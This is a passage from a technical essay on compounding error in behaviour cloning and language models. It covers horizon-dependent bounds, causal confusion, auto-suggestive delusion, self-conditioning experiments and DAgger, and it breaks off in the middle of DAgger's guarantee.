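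If $u$ stays constant as the task gets longer, the extra cost is linear in $H$. But $\varepsilon'$ is the rate of disagreement in the states that the learner itself reaches, and cloning controls only the rate in the expert's states, which is the $\varepsilon$ of the quadratic bound. Recoverability means that the expert could repair the mistake, but a clone may not have learned how to.

The comma.ai policy trained only on logged driving usually couldn't correct a slight drift out of position, which any licensed driver can do. To get the linear bound in practice, a developer needs the learner to have low error in the states it reaches itself, so Ross and colleagues had the expert label those states during training.

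### When the horizon drops out

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. In their 2024 paper on behaviour cloning, Foster and colleagues instead analysed how low the error gets after training on $N$ complete trajectories. Under their conditions, this analysis removes the extra dependence on horizon.

The idea is easiest to see for an expert that never acts at random. Suppose training chooses among $M$ candidate policies, one of which is the expert's own. Take a bad candidate, which departs from the expert somewhere on a fraction $\delta$ of the expert's trajectories. It survives training only if none of the $N$ recorded trajectories exposes it, and the chance of that is $(1-\delta)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\delta N}$. The chance that any of the $M$ candidates is this bad and still survives is therefore at most $M e^{-\delta N}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability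 $\eta$ gives

$$\delta \;\le\; \frac{\ln(M/\eta)}{N}$$

Until the clone departs from the expert's actions, it earns the same reward as the expert. If the total reward in a trajectory lies between 0 and $R$, departing can reduce its reward by at most $R$, so the expected shortfall is at most $R\,\ln(M/\eta)/N$, which has no explicit dependence on the horizon.

If $\ln(M/\eta)$ is 100 and the log holds 10,000 trajectories, the clone departs from the expert on at most 1% of trajectories, whether they have 100 steps or 1,000. This is consistent with the quadratic bound. Longer trajectories contain more decisions, so the clone's first mistakes must be rarer per step when the number of trajectories stays the same. The worked example above held the error rate at one in 10,000 as the task grew, but under these conditions that rate would fall.

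The argument is different for experts who act at random, because no single action is the right one. It relies on log loss, because minimising log loss fits the probability of whole trajectories, just as it does for a language model's whole responses. Foster and colleagues use the Hellinger distance to measure how far the clone's distribution over trajectories is from the expert's. They bound this distance, which in turn bounds the difference in expected return. For random experts the shortfall generally shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

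They also proved that consulting the expert during training can't improve on log-loss cloning in the worst case, unless one assumes more about the candidate policies. So the advantage Ross and colleagues found in expert correction depends on the problem.

Each condition in the result excludes some real cases:

- The total reward has to stay bounded as the task gets longer. A reward for reaching the destination satisfies this. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = H$ and the shortfall may grow linearly, which is still better than quadratically.
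- The candidates have to be equally easy to learn at every horizon. One network that handles all steps qualifies. A separate rule for each step does not, because $\ln M$ then grows with $H$.
- One of the candidates has to match the expert. A person may react to a sound that the camera does not record, or to something that happened a minute earlier. Then some error remains however much data the clone sees, and the quadratic argument applies to what remains. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this case, in which letting the learner practise in its own states can matter more.

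Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee is only that the clone seldom leaves the expert's states. Its behaviour after leaving is still undetermined, and it could fail completely on the 1% of trajectories where it leaves.

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on, among other tasks, Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. They cloned experts at several horizons, and the shortfall did not grow with the horizon. The experts were trained agents, not people. The clone can receive the same observations that such an expert acts on, and a neural network can represent the expert's policy because that policy is itself a neural network. The experiments therefore support the theory in a setting where its main condition nearly holds by construction, and they are weaker evidence about logs of human behaviour.

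### Continuous actions, and two systems that look alike

In the argument above, a clone either takes the expert's action or departs from it. That distinction makes sense for a game controller with a few buttons, but a steering wheel has infinitely many positions, so the clone will always be off by some fraction of a degree. The question is then whether these small errors stay small.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that small errors can grow exponentially with the horizon even if the system is stable, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. Stable here means that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. The expert is deterministic, and its action changes smoothly with the state, with no jumps or sharp corners. The learner sees the expert's trajectories but does not know how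 the system responds to actions.

For some families of these problems, cloning can bring the error on the expert's own states down to a small $\varepsilon_N$. But for every method that returns a smooth, deterministic policy, there is a problem in the family on which the cost in use is at least about

$$1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_N$$

up to a constant factor and a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The multiplier is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. Adding the same random noise in every state does not help. Nor does knowing the reward, so the result also covers offline reinforcement learning.

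#### A sketch of the proof

The core of the proof is a pair of systems that the expert's log cannot tell apart. The state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the agent adds a push to each, $p_x$ and $p_y$. With one choice of the constants that Simchowitz and colleagues allow, the systems are

$$\text{A:}\quad x' = 1.4x + 0.6y + p_x,\qquad y' = -0.6x + 0.2y + p_y$$

$$\text{B:}\quad x' = -0.9x + 0.6y + p_x,\qquad y' = 0.2y + p_y$$

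where $x'$ and $y'$ are the values at the next step. Each system has its own expert. In A, the expert's pushes are $p_x = -1.4x - 0.6y$ and $p_y = 0.6x$. In B, they are $p_x = 0.9x - 0.6y$ and $p_y = 0$. Either expert brings its own system to $x' = 0$ and $y' = 0.2y$.

If every recorded trajectory in this region starts with $x = 0$, then $x$ stays at zero and both experts push by $-0.6y$ in the $x$ direction, so their logs are identical. The logs record how the experts respond to $y$ but not how they respond to $x$.

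A smooth clone that matches the log must therefore use something close to $p_x = ax - 0.6y$ near the origin, with a number $a$ that the data do not determine. Substituting this into the equations gives

$$\text{A:}\quad x' = (1.4 + a)\,x \qquad\qquad \text{B:}\quad x' = (-0.9 + a)\,x$$

$x$ shrinks in A only if $a$ is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in B only if $a$ is between −0.1 and 1.9. No value of $a$ makes $x$ shrink in both systems. The best compromise is $a = -0.25$, but $x$ still grows by 15% per step in either system, so an error of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 50 steps.

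An agent that did nothing would be safe in both systems. In A, a positive $x$ drives $y$ negative, and the term $0.6y$ then pulls $x$ back. The expert's push cancels this pull and replaces it with a better correction, $-1.4x$. The clone learns from the log to cancel the pull, but the log does not contain the replacement.

A clone that started with $x$ exactly zero would stay there, so something must introduce the first error. Simchowitz and colleagues add a separate region in which the expert follows a curved function that the clone can only approximate from a finite log. From that region the expert lands exactly on the origin, but the clone lands slightly to one side, and this small error in $x$ then grows.

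Smoothness matters because a smooth policy is nearly a straight line over small distances, so one number $a$ describes its response to small errors. A policy with memory could try one response and switch to another if $x$ grew. Simchowitz and colleagues found that more complex policies did better in simulations of their hard system, and those that committed to several actions at a time avoided the exponential growth. Ordinary cloning with squared error did badly, and its performance in use got worse during training even as its error on held-out expert data fell. Pushing at random worked better than any learned policy because the system calmed down by itself.

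#### Unstable systems and spread data

If the system is unstable when nobody acts, a more flexible policy is no longer enough. Simchowitz and colleagues construct smooth problems in which every expert keeps its system under control, but any learner that has only the expert's trajectories can incur a loss proportional to $2^H\varepsilon_N$, up to the maximum possible loss. This holds even if the learner's policy is random, discontinuous or dependent on the entire history. Over 20 steps, the factor $2^H$ is about a million. The proof requires a state with enough dimensions, about 43 for a horizon of 100, and one-dimensional unstable systems can be easier to imitate. The result also describes the worst case, so a particular unstable robot may still be easy to imitate.

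Better data can prevent the problem. In the example, one recorded state with a small nonzero $x$ would distinguish A from B, because the expert in A pushes against $x$ and the expert in B pushes along with it. Simchowitz and colleagues prove more generally that simple cloning works if the expert's states are sufficiently spread, meaning roughly that their probability density is smooth over a region and that few of them lie near its edge. The expert must also be able to steady the system, both policies must be smooth, and the clone's error on the expert's states must already be small. The clone's loss in use is then at most proportional to the horizon times that error, plus a term for the states near the edge. Small random disturbances to the expert's actions can produce this spread.

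If the learner knew how the system responds to actions, it could also avoid this problem by rejecting every policy that fails to stabilize the system. However, the search might take an impractical amount of computation.

#### Why both results hold

The results of Foster and colleagues and of Simchowitz and colleagues do not conflict, because a clone can match the expert exactly in the first setting but not in the second. Foster and colleagues' guarantee becomes useful when the clone's trajectories are, with high probability, ones the expert could have produced. If a deterministic expert steers by exactly 3.1416 degrees and the clone by 3.1417, the clone's trajectory is no longer one of these. With continuous actions, such a mismatch happens at practically every step, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound on the shortfall is $R$, which holds even for an untrained policy.

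In a simple example from Simchowitz and colleagues, a learner sees $N$ exact samples of an unknown function whose slope is never steeper than 1 on the interval from 0 to 1. It can estimate the function to within about $1/N$, but the probability that its estimate is exactly right at a new point is zero. Rounding the actions to a grid restores exact agreement but introduces its own error, which can compound in the same way.

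Walker2d has continuous actions, yet cloning did not get worse with the horizon there. The lower bound shows that some systems that look benign are hard to clone, but Walker2d may not be one of them. Some randomness in the expert's actions would also make the problem easier, because two overlapping distributions can match closely where two exact values can't, and because the randomness spreads the data. For a new robot, a developer can't tell from the log alone which of the two results applies.

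### The $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ argument about language models

Language models choose from a finite list of tokens, so exact agreement is possible, and the horizon-free analysis applies to them more naturally than to robots. Yet the best-known claim about compounding error, made by Yann LeCun when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, is that language models must fail because of it.

LeCun presented it in a debate at New York University about whether language models need sensory grounding, which the programme of NYU's *The Philosophy of Deep Learning* conference dates to 24 March 2023. The slides he used a year later give the same argument in full. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, lets $\varepsilon$ be the probability that any produced token leads outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

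$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

LeCun concluded that models that generate one token at a time are "doomed", and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the claim in September 2025. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the idea back to LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

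The formula describes the same process as the no-recovery column of the table above, but it gives the chance of having made no mistake, whereas the column counts the steps after the first one. That chance halves every $\ln 2/\varepsilon$ tokens, which is about 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and about 700, or roughly a page of English, at 0.1%.

#### The assumptions

Miranda lists three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. The algebra follows from these assumptions, so the dispute is about whether they hold for real models.

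The assumption that errors are independent matters least. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the chance that token $t$ leaves the set of correct answers, given that every earlier token stayed inside. The probability of a correct answer is exactly the product of the terms $1-\varepsilon_t$, whether or not errors are independent. The exponential decay comes from assuming that $\varepsilon_t$ stays constant. If $\varepsilon_t$ falls quickly enough as an answer proceeds, for example because the hard decisions come early, the product need not approach zero.

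Whether the assumption of no recovery holds depends on what counts as leaving the set of correct answers. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 6 is 112, checks the multiplication and corrects the answer to 102. If the wrong number counts as leaving the set, the model has recovered, and the formula is wrong for models that can do this. Counting only mistakes that the model never repairs makes recovery impossible by definition. But then $\varepsilon$ is the rate of unrepaired mistakes, which may be far lower than the rate of ordinary ones and can't be calculated from the model's token-by-token accuracy.

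Recovery changes the result a great deal. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of going off course at each token and, once off course, a 2% chance of recovering at each token. Its chance of being on course levels off at about 95%, however long the output. Without recovery, its chance of still being on course after 10,000 tokens would be about 1 in 22,000. Miranda proposes fitting both models, with and without recovery, to data from systems that include a *verifier*, a program that accepts or rejects each step, such as the proof checker Lean. The system can retry a rejected step. He reports no results from this test in his post.

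The horizon-free analysis gives another reason to doubt a constant $\varepsilon$. If the expert is deterministic and the model can represent it, training on $N$ long documents limits the chance that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a document, so the rate of departures per token must be lower for longer documents. Human text only partly meets these conditions, and a user's prompt may be unlike any of the training documents.

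Some of these points came up in LeCun's 2024 interview with Lex Fridman. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption, and that Fridman asked whether training might make a model correct itself. A commenter in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objected to a related step. The probability of an exact long text shrinks with its length under almost any model, so a text can be very unlikely under the training distribution and still be coherent and true.

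LeCun has compared his argument to the weakness of behaviour cloning, which needs examples of how to correct mistakes as well as examples of correct behaviour. This comparison is a better argument than the formula because it makes recovery depend on the training data, so a model might be able to learn it.

#### Success on long tasks

The natural test is to see how success falls as tasks get longer. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to models. For each model, they estimated the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. This length was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, and had doubled roughly every seven months across the leading models released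 since 2019.

Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), found that a simple model fits these data well. In this model, each agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, so its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task. An agent that completes half of the 50-minute tasks would complete a quarter of the 100-minute tasks.

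This has the shape of LeCun's formula and supports part of his claim. These agents could run their code, read the error messages and try again, but their success still fell steadily with task length, so they evidently did not recover from every error. The fit does not prove a constant rate, because longer tasks may also be harder in other ways, and an average over many tasks can hide different patterns in each.

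The data fit the rest of the claim badly. An agent may write tens of thousands of tokens on a task of this length. If it wrote 20,000 and succeeded half the time, the formula would imply a fatal mistake rate of about 1 in 29,000 tokens, far below the 1% or 0.1% that makes the argument look decisive. Writing one token at a time didn't fix the rate either. Autoregressive models doubled their time horizon every seven months, which on Ord's model means that their failure rate per minute halved every seven months. LeCun has granted that training can make $\varepsilon$ smaller but objects that it can't make it zero. It doesn't have to be zero, because tasks have finite lengths, and for any finite length a small enough $\varepsilon$ makes success likely.

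Agents of this kind have been trained with rewards as well as by imitation, and they work with tools that expose their mistakes. Their results refute the claim that autoregressive models can't improve at long tasks, but don't show how well a model trained only by imitation would recover from its mistakes.

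## What a log of actions leaves out

A log records what people did, but often not why. A driver brakes because of a pedestrian, and a trader buys because of a private tip. If the reason is hard to pick out in the log, or missing from it, a policy can predict the recorded actions very well and still act badly. This problem differs from compounding error, which begins with an imperfect fit that a larger log usually improves.

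### The brake light

*Causal confusion* is the mistake of basing an action on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second network gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only when the car is already braking.

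Training can favour a policy that relies on the brake light, because such a policy almost always matches the driver. Suppose a driver makes ten decisions a second and brakes once a minute, for three seconds, and the light shows whether the driver was braking a tenth of a second ago. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on agrees with the driver on 598 of every 600 decisions, or 99.7%. It is wrong only when the driver starts braking and when the driver stops. If this policy controlled the car, it would never start braking, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

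De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In Pong, they printed it as a small number on the screen. The policy trained with the number predicted held-out demonstrations better than one trained on the plain screen, but it scored lower when it played. Across the tasks, policies without the previous action approached the expert's score as they were trained on more demonstrations, while policies with it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely.

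In an experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, a driving policy that was given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that was not. But it had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4) and interventions (2.9 against 1.3), though the collision counts varied widely.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the same problem as the copycat problem, in which a policy infers its previous action from recent observations and repeats it. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists other cases, including driving policies that receive their own speed as input and learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and robots that respond to the camera's viewpoint instead of the instruction.

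To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could run with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then ran it in the environment with different subsets of inputs and kept the subsets that earned more reward. This took tens of trial runs on the simpler tasks, but a fixed log cannot provide that interaction.

### Rare evidence and missing evidence

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) accept that policies copy their own past actions but dispute that a causal confound is the reason. In their example, a car approaches a yellow light and brakes by mistake. That action becomes an input to the next decision, and because the previous action is the best predictor of the next one, the car keeps braking. They regard this as ordinary covariate shift, made worse by a feedback loop.

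Spencer and colleagues argue that the learner in these experiments could see everything the expert acted on, so cloning would find the right rule if it had a flexible enough network and unlimited data covering every combination of inputs. The braking example supports this argument. Two decisions in every 600 show that the driver responds to the pedestrian and not the light, so ten times as much driving contains ten times as many of these decisions. Spencer and colleagues also report that they got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks when they repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan's team, had found cloning weak.

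They divide imitation problems into three regimes:

- In the *Easy* regime, one of the candidate policies matches the expert. Enough data brings the error close to zero, and cloning works.
- In the *Goldilocks* regime, no candidate matches the expert exactly, but the expert at least occasionally visits every state the learner will reach. Suppose the learner reaches no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert did. The extra cost of cloning is then at most $CuH\varepsilon$, where $u$ is again the most that one wrong action can cost once the expert takes over. With $C = 10$, $u = 1$, 1,000 steps and one error in 10,000, this bound is 1, against 100 for the quadratic bound.
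- In the *Hard* regime, no candidate matches the expert, and the learner reaches states the expert never visited. In the worst case the cost grows with the square of the horizon, unless the expert gives further help.

Many popular tests of imitation learning are Easy by this standard, including Walker2d, which Foster and colleagues also used. With 25 expert trajectories, plain cloning scored 5,349 on Walker2d, compared with the expert's 5,496, and it matched the expert's perfect score of 500 at balancing a pole on a cart.

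Spencer and colleagues concede that if the expert acts on something the learner can't observe, cloning can fail even with unlimited data. Cloning can also fail when the log includes what the expert acted on but always alongside something else, because the learner can't tell which one mattered. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a person teaches a robot to make coffee, and the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. More demonstrations with the same arrangement would not reveal the mistake, but a demonstration with the bowl elsewhere might.

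Another option is to record more about the person. *GABRIL* (2025) records where the human was looking and uses this to steer the policy towards the parts of the image that mattered. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* reports that each form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, apart from asking the expert for corrections, which is expensive.

### When a model's own action becomes false evidence

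A more serious problem arises when the log omits the expert's reason for an action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses a failure called *auto-suggestive delusion*, in which a model treats its own action as evidence of information that only the expert had.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a stock trader who can tell, perhaps from a private source, whether a stock is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before a rise, sells before a fall and always makes a profit. The log contains the trades and the profits but not the private information. If rises and falls are equally common, a model trained on this log correctly learns that, in the log, the trader buys half the time and a profit follows every trade.

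Now let the model trade. It has no private information, so it buys or sells at random, and half its trades lose money. Yet after each trade it predicts a profit with certainty. For the human trader's purchases, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{rise} \mid \text{buy}) = \frac{P(\text{buy} \mid \text{rise})\,P(\text{rise})}{P(\text{buy})} = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12} = 1$$

The model applies the same inference to its own purchase, which had nothing to do with any coming rise. The right calculation leaves out the factor $P(\text{buy} \mid \text{rise})$ and its normaliser. In the notation of causal inference, where *do* marks an action set independently of its usual causes,

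$$P(\text{rise} \mid do(\text{buy})) = P(\text{rise}) = \tfrac12$$

This problem arises even though the model reproduces the trader's action frequencies exactly and its cloning loss is as low as the visible information allows. More records of the same trader would only confirm that every trade makes a profit. Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem remains even if the log contains every possible sequence of actions and observations.

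The damage can grow when the model acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, where one paid out 75% of the time and the others 25% each. An expert who knew which machine was best chose it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model had all these probabilities but was not told which machine was best.

Suppose the model tries machine 3 and loses. The loss should multiply the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, by $0.25/0.75 = 1/3$. But the model also treats its own choice as the expert's, which multiplies the odds by $0.6/0.1 = 6$. The combined factor is 2, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. In one run of 20 rounds, it chose machine 3 nineteen times and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. In two of the three runs, the model settled mainly on a wrong machine. When the researchers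 removed the false evidence, it came to favour machine 1 in all three. Three runs are too few to show how often the model settles on a wrong machine.

The effect is small if the model's observations already reveal what the expert knew. If they include the trader's private source, for example, the trade itself adds no information.

Douglas and colleagues used a padlock game to test the idea on a small transformer. The player flips 15 switches, one at a time, until they match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code never changed, but the last five varied from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so they never had to try again after a wrong guess. The model learned the ten fixed digits but could only guess the other five. It still predicted that the lock would open, as it always had for the experts.

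The gap between the model's predictions and the true chance of success, measured as KL divergence, was 1.39 nats after training on expert games. Further training on the model's own attempts, including failures, reduced it to 0.18. The rate at which the model found the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, while the rate for a model not trained on the expert games was 0.05%. In this game, nearly all the skill came from the expert log, and training on the model's own experience mainly corrected its predictions.

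### The three-card game

A return-conditioned model can choose poorly even if the log shows everything the players could see. A single log entry does not show how skilled the player was, so a good first move may look bad because most players followed it with poor ones. The model then chooses its present action as if a less skilled player will choose the later ones, which Douglas and colleagues call *predictor-policy incoherence*.

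In one example game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time. A sequence that starts with a diamond but includes a heart always loses.

Suppose the log comes from players who choose at random. Each of the eight sequences then makes up an eighth of the games. Wins with three diamonds are $1/8$ of all games, and wins that start with a heart are $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$. Together they make $3/8$, so

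$$P(\text{diamond first} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{1/8}{3/8} = \frac13$$

If an operator asks the model for a winning game, it opens with a diamond only one time in three. The random players did so half the time, so asking for success has made the best opening rarer. After a diamond, however, the model plays two more diamonds, because every winning game that starts with a diamond continues that way. It therefore wins every game it opens with a diamond and half of those it opens with a heart:

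$$\frac13 \times 1 + \frac23 \times \frac12 = \frac23$$

The model is skilled enough that a diamond would be the better opening, but its first choice reflects the random players' one-in-four chance of finishing the sequence. With a billion more random games, the answer would still be one third.

Suppose we then train the model on its own games and again ask for a win. A diamond opening now leads to a win every time and a heart opening half the time, so each retraining doubles the odds of a diamond opening. After $k$ retrainings, the probability of opening with a diamond is $2^k/(2^k+2)$.

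| Player | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model asked to win | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| After four | 8/9 | 17/18 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that, in games of fixed length with a win-or-lose reward at the end, repeating this process leads to an optimal policy. They assume that the first policy gives every action a nonzero probability in every situation and that the model fits each new set of games exactly.

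They then tested retraining on noughts and crosses. They first trained a Decision Transformer, a return-conditioned model, with 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games. They asked it to win against an opponent that moved at random, then retrained it on 10,000 of the games it played. They did two rounds of play and retraining, and averaged the results of four repeats of the experiment. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5.

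| Model | Score moving first | Score moving second |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked to win | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Asked to win | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After one retraining | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| After two | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The scores rose even in games where the model moved second, although it always moved first in the games used for retraining. The measured incoherence did not fall steadily. In games where the model moved first, incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the limit. But the experiment supports the claim that retraining improves play more strongly than the claim that it does so by removing incoherence.

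### Language models that continue their own errors

A text leaves out much of what shaped it, such as what the author knew and how carefully they worked. Douglas and colleagues imagine a language model that guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper. People who name a paper's author usually know who it was, so when the model continues from its own guess, it may treat the name as established and build on it.

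A mistake can also be false evidence that the author is careless. Suppose nine in ten people who write out sums are careful and get 1% of lines wrong, while the tenth is careless and gets 30% wrong. Before seeing any work, a good predictor gives each line a 3.9% chance of being wrong. That chance rises to 23% after one wrong line and about 30% after two. These predictions are sensible for human authors, but a model that samples its own next line from them will make more mistakes after an unlucky first one.

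In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of effect, which they call *self-conditioning*. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

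Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong. By this measure, a constant error rate would give constant accuracy. Accuracy instead fell over successive turns, so LeCun's assumption of a constant $\varepsilon$ was too optimistic for these models.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' past answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models lost some accuracy even when all the past answers were correct, which is an effect of the history's length. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were nearly perfect after a correct history, but they too became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose. The results fit the careless-author account but don't rule out simpler kinds of copying.

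#### Which models escape

Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to complete the task rather than produce the most likely continuation of the text. Or the models may have solved each turn from scratch, since their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context and their new reasoning did not refer to earlier answers.

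Reward training alone probably doesn't explain the effect. Users can switch off reasoning in the hybrid Qwen3 models, according to *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026), so the same trained model can show the effect in one mode and not in the other. Removing older turns from the context also helped models that did not reason, which supports the second explanation. This works for a running total, where only the latest value matters, but not for tasks that depend on the whole history. Asking models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results.

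Later work shows that long tasks do not always cause this decline. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models of the same sizes kept a simple counter reliably, because adding one is much easier than looking up and adding a two-digit number. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model carried exact values through 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones. Repeated sampling made the arithmetic reliable, so the model had no earlier errors to continue.

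Not every failure on a long task is self-conditioning. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) recommends comparing a normal run with one whose history has been repaired, because ordinary compounding can also produce a low success rate. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, problems specific to long tasks accounted for 52% of GPT-5.4's errors and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. The most common of these problems were correct steps that started from an earlier wrong result, which do not show that the model has become more error-prone. Sinha and colleagues judged that between 20% and 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks resembled self-conditioning, but they classified the failures by hand.

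Armstrong's main experiment isolates how a model responds to its own words. The experimenter filled in "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a related question. The forced answer contained no new information about chess, but it shifted the next answer. In each of the 22 open-weight models Armstrong studied, removing one internal signal eliminated most of the shift. In the main version, the model played a person answering a survey, and a real person's answers tend to be consistent, so some of the model's consistency was appropriate. Three of the models had no instruction tuning. Their tuned counterparts more often responded to the signal in the opposite direction, so later training changed the effect without removing it.

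A model that reasons in writing can still be misled when the task directs its attention to a wrong answer. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models difficult problems with one or two incorrect solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. The table shows accuracy on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition.

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution | Two wrong solutions |
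|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of late 2025, lost little accuracy here and almost none on some of the other competitions. The smaller models lost much more, and telling them that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In an arithmetic puzzle, their new attempts were closer in structure to the wrong solution than attempts made from scratch were. The wrong solutions came from a few open models, so for most of the models tested, this is evidence about errors in the context generally, not only their own.

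In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into conversations, either as the model's own earlier replies or as the user's suggestions. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 38% of their performance on spatial reasoning problems and 40% on coding. Ordinary reward training did not solve the problem in the smaller models the researchers trained. Reward training on conversations with planted mistakes improved performance in such conversations by 43% to 60% over ordinary reward training.

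Planted mistakes were much less useful in supervised training. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into worked solutions and trained models to recognise and correct them. The models improved little. They corrected the planted errors better than their own, which they often repeated even after noticing them.

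## Adding the missing states to the data

A log of careful behaviour lacks examples of recovery. Developers can add them, but every method requires something outside the fixed log, such as a formula for the right correction or an expert who remains available.

### Shifting the camera's view

ALVINN was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads seen from many positions and angles (*ALVINN*, 1989). He used generated pictures mainly because real ones in every kind of light and weather would have been laborious to collect. He also expected trouble with recordings of real driving, because the network would have to learn how to return to the road centre after a mistake.

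Pomerleau met this problem when he began to train the network on live video of a person driving down the middle of the road. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes his solution, which was to shift and rotate each image in software. He made 14 new images from each original, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 metres to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees. He paired each new image with the steering that would take the van to the point the driver was heading for, a fixed distance ahead. After about five minutes of training on video of a person driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

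In 2016, an NVIDIA team used a later version of the same idea, adding artificial off-centre views to its training data. This works for lane keeping because the camera's geometry is known and a formula gives the right steering correction. No such formula exists for a conversation that has gone wrong. The extra images also include only the variations the engineer chose. One ALVINN network, trained on a faint dirt road with a ditch on its right, learned to steer mostly by the ditch. When the van drove the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side.

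### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. It needs no formula for corrections, because the expert supplies them:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the record by cloning.
2. The newest policy performs the task. The expert may control a randomly chosen share of the steps, which shrinks from round to round.
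3. The expert states what it would have done in each state that came up.
4. The developer adds these states and answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for $N$ rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The learner's actions determine which states enter the data, but the training targets are always the expert's actions.

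The guarantee uses $\varepsilon_N$, the lowest average error that any single candidate policy could achieve on the states from all $N$ rounds. If each round contains enough trajectories and the number of rounds is roughly proportional to $uH$, then at least one of the trained policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi_E) + uH\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

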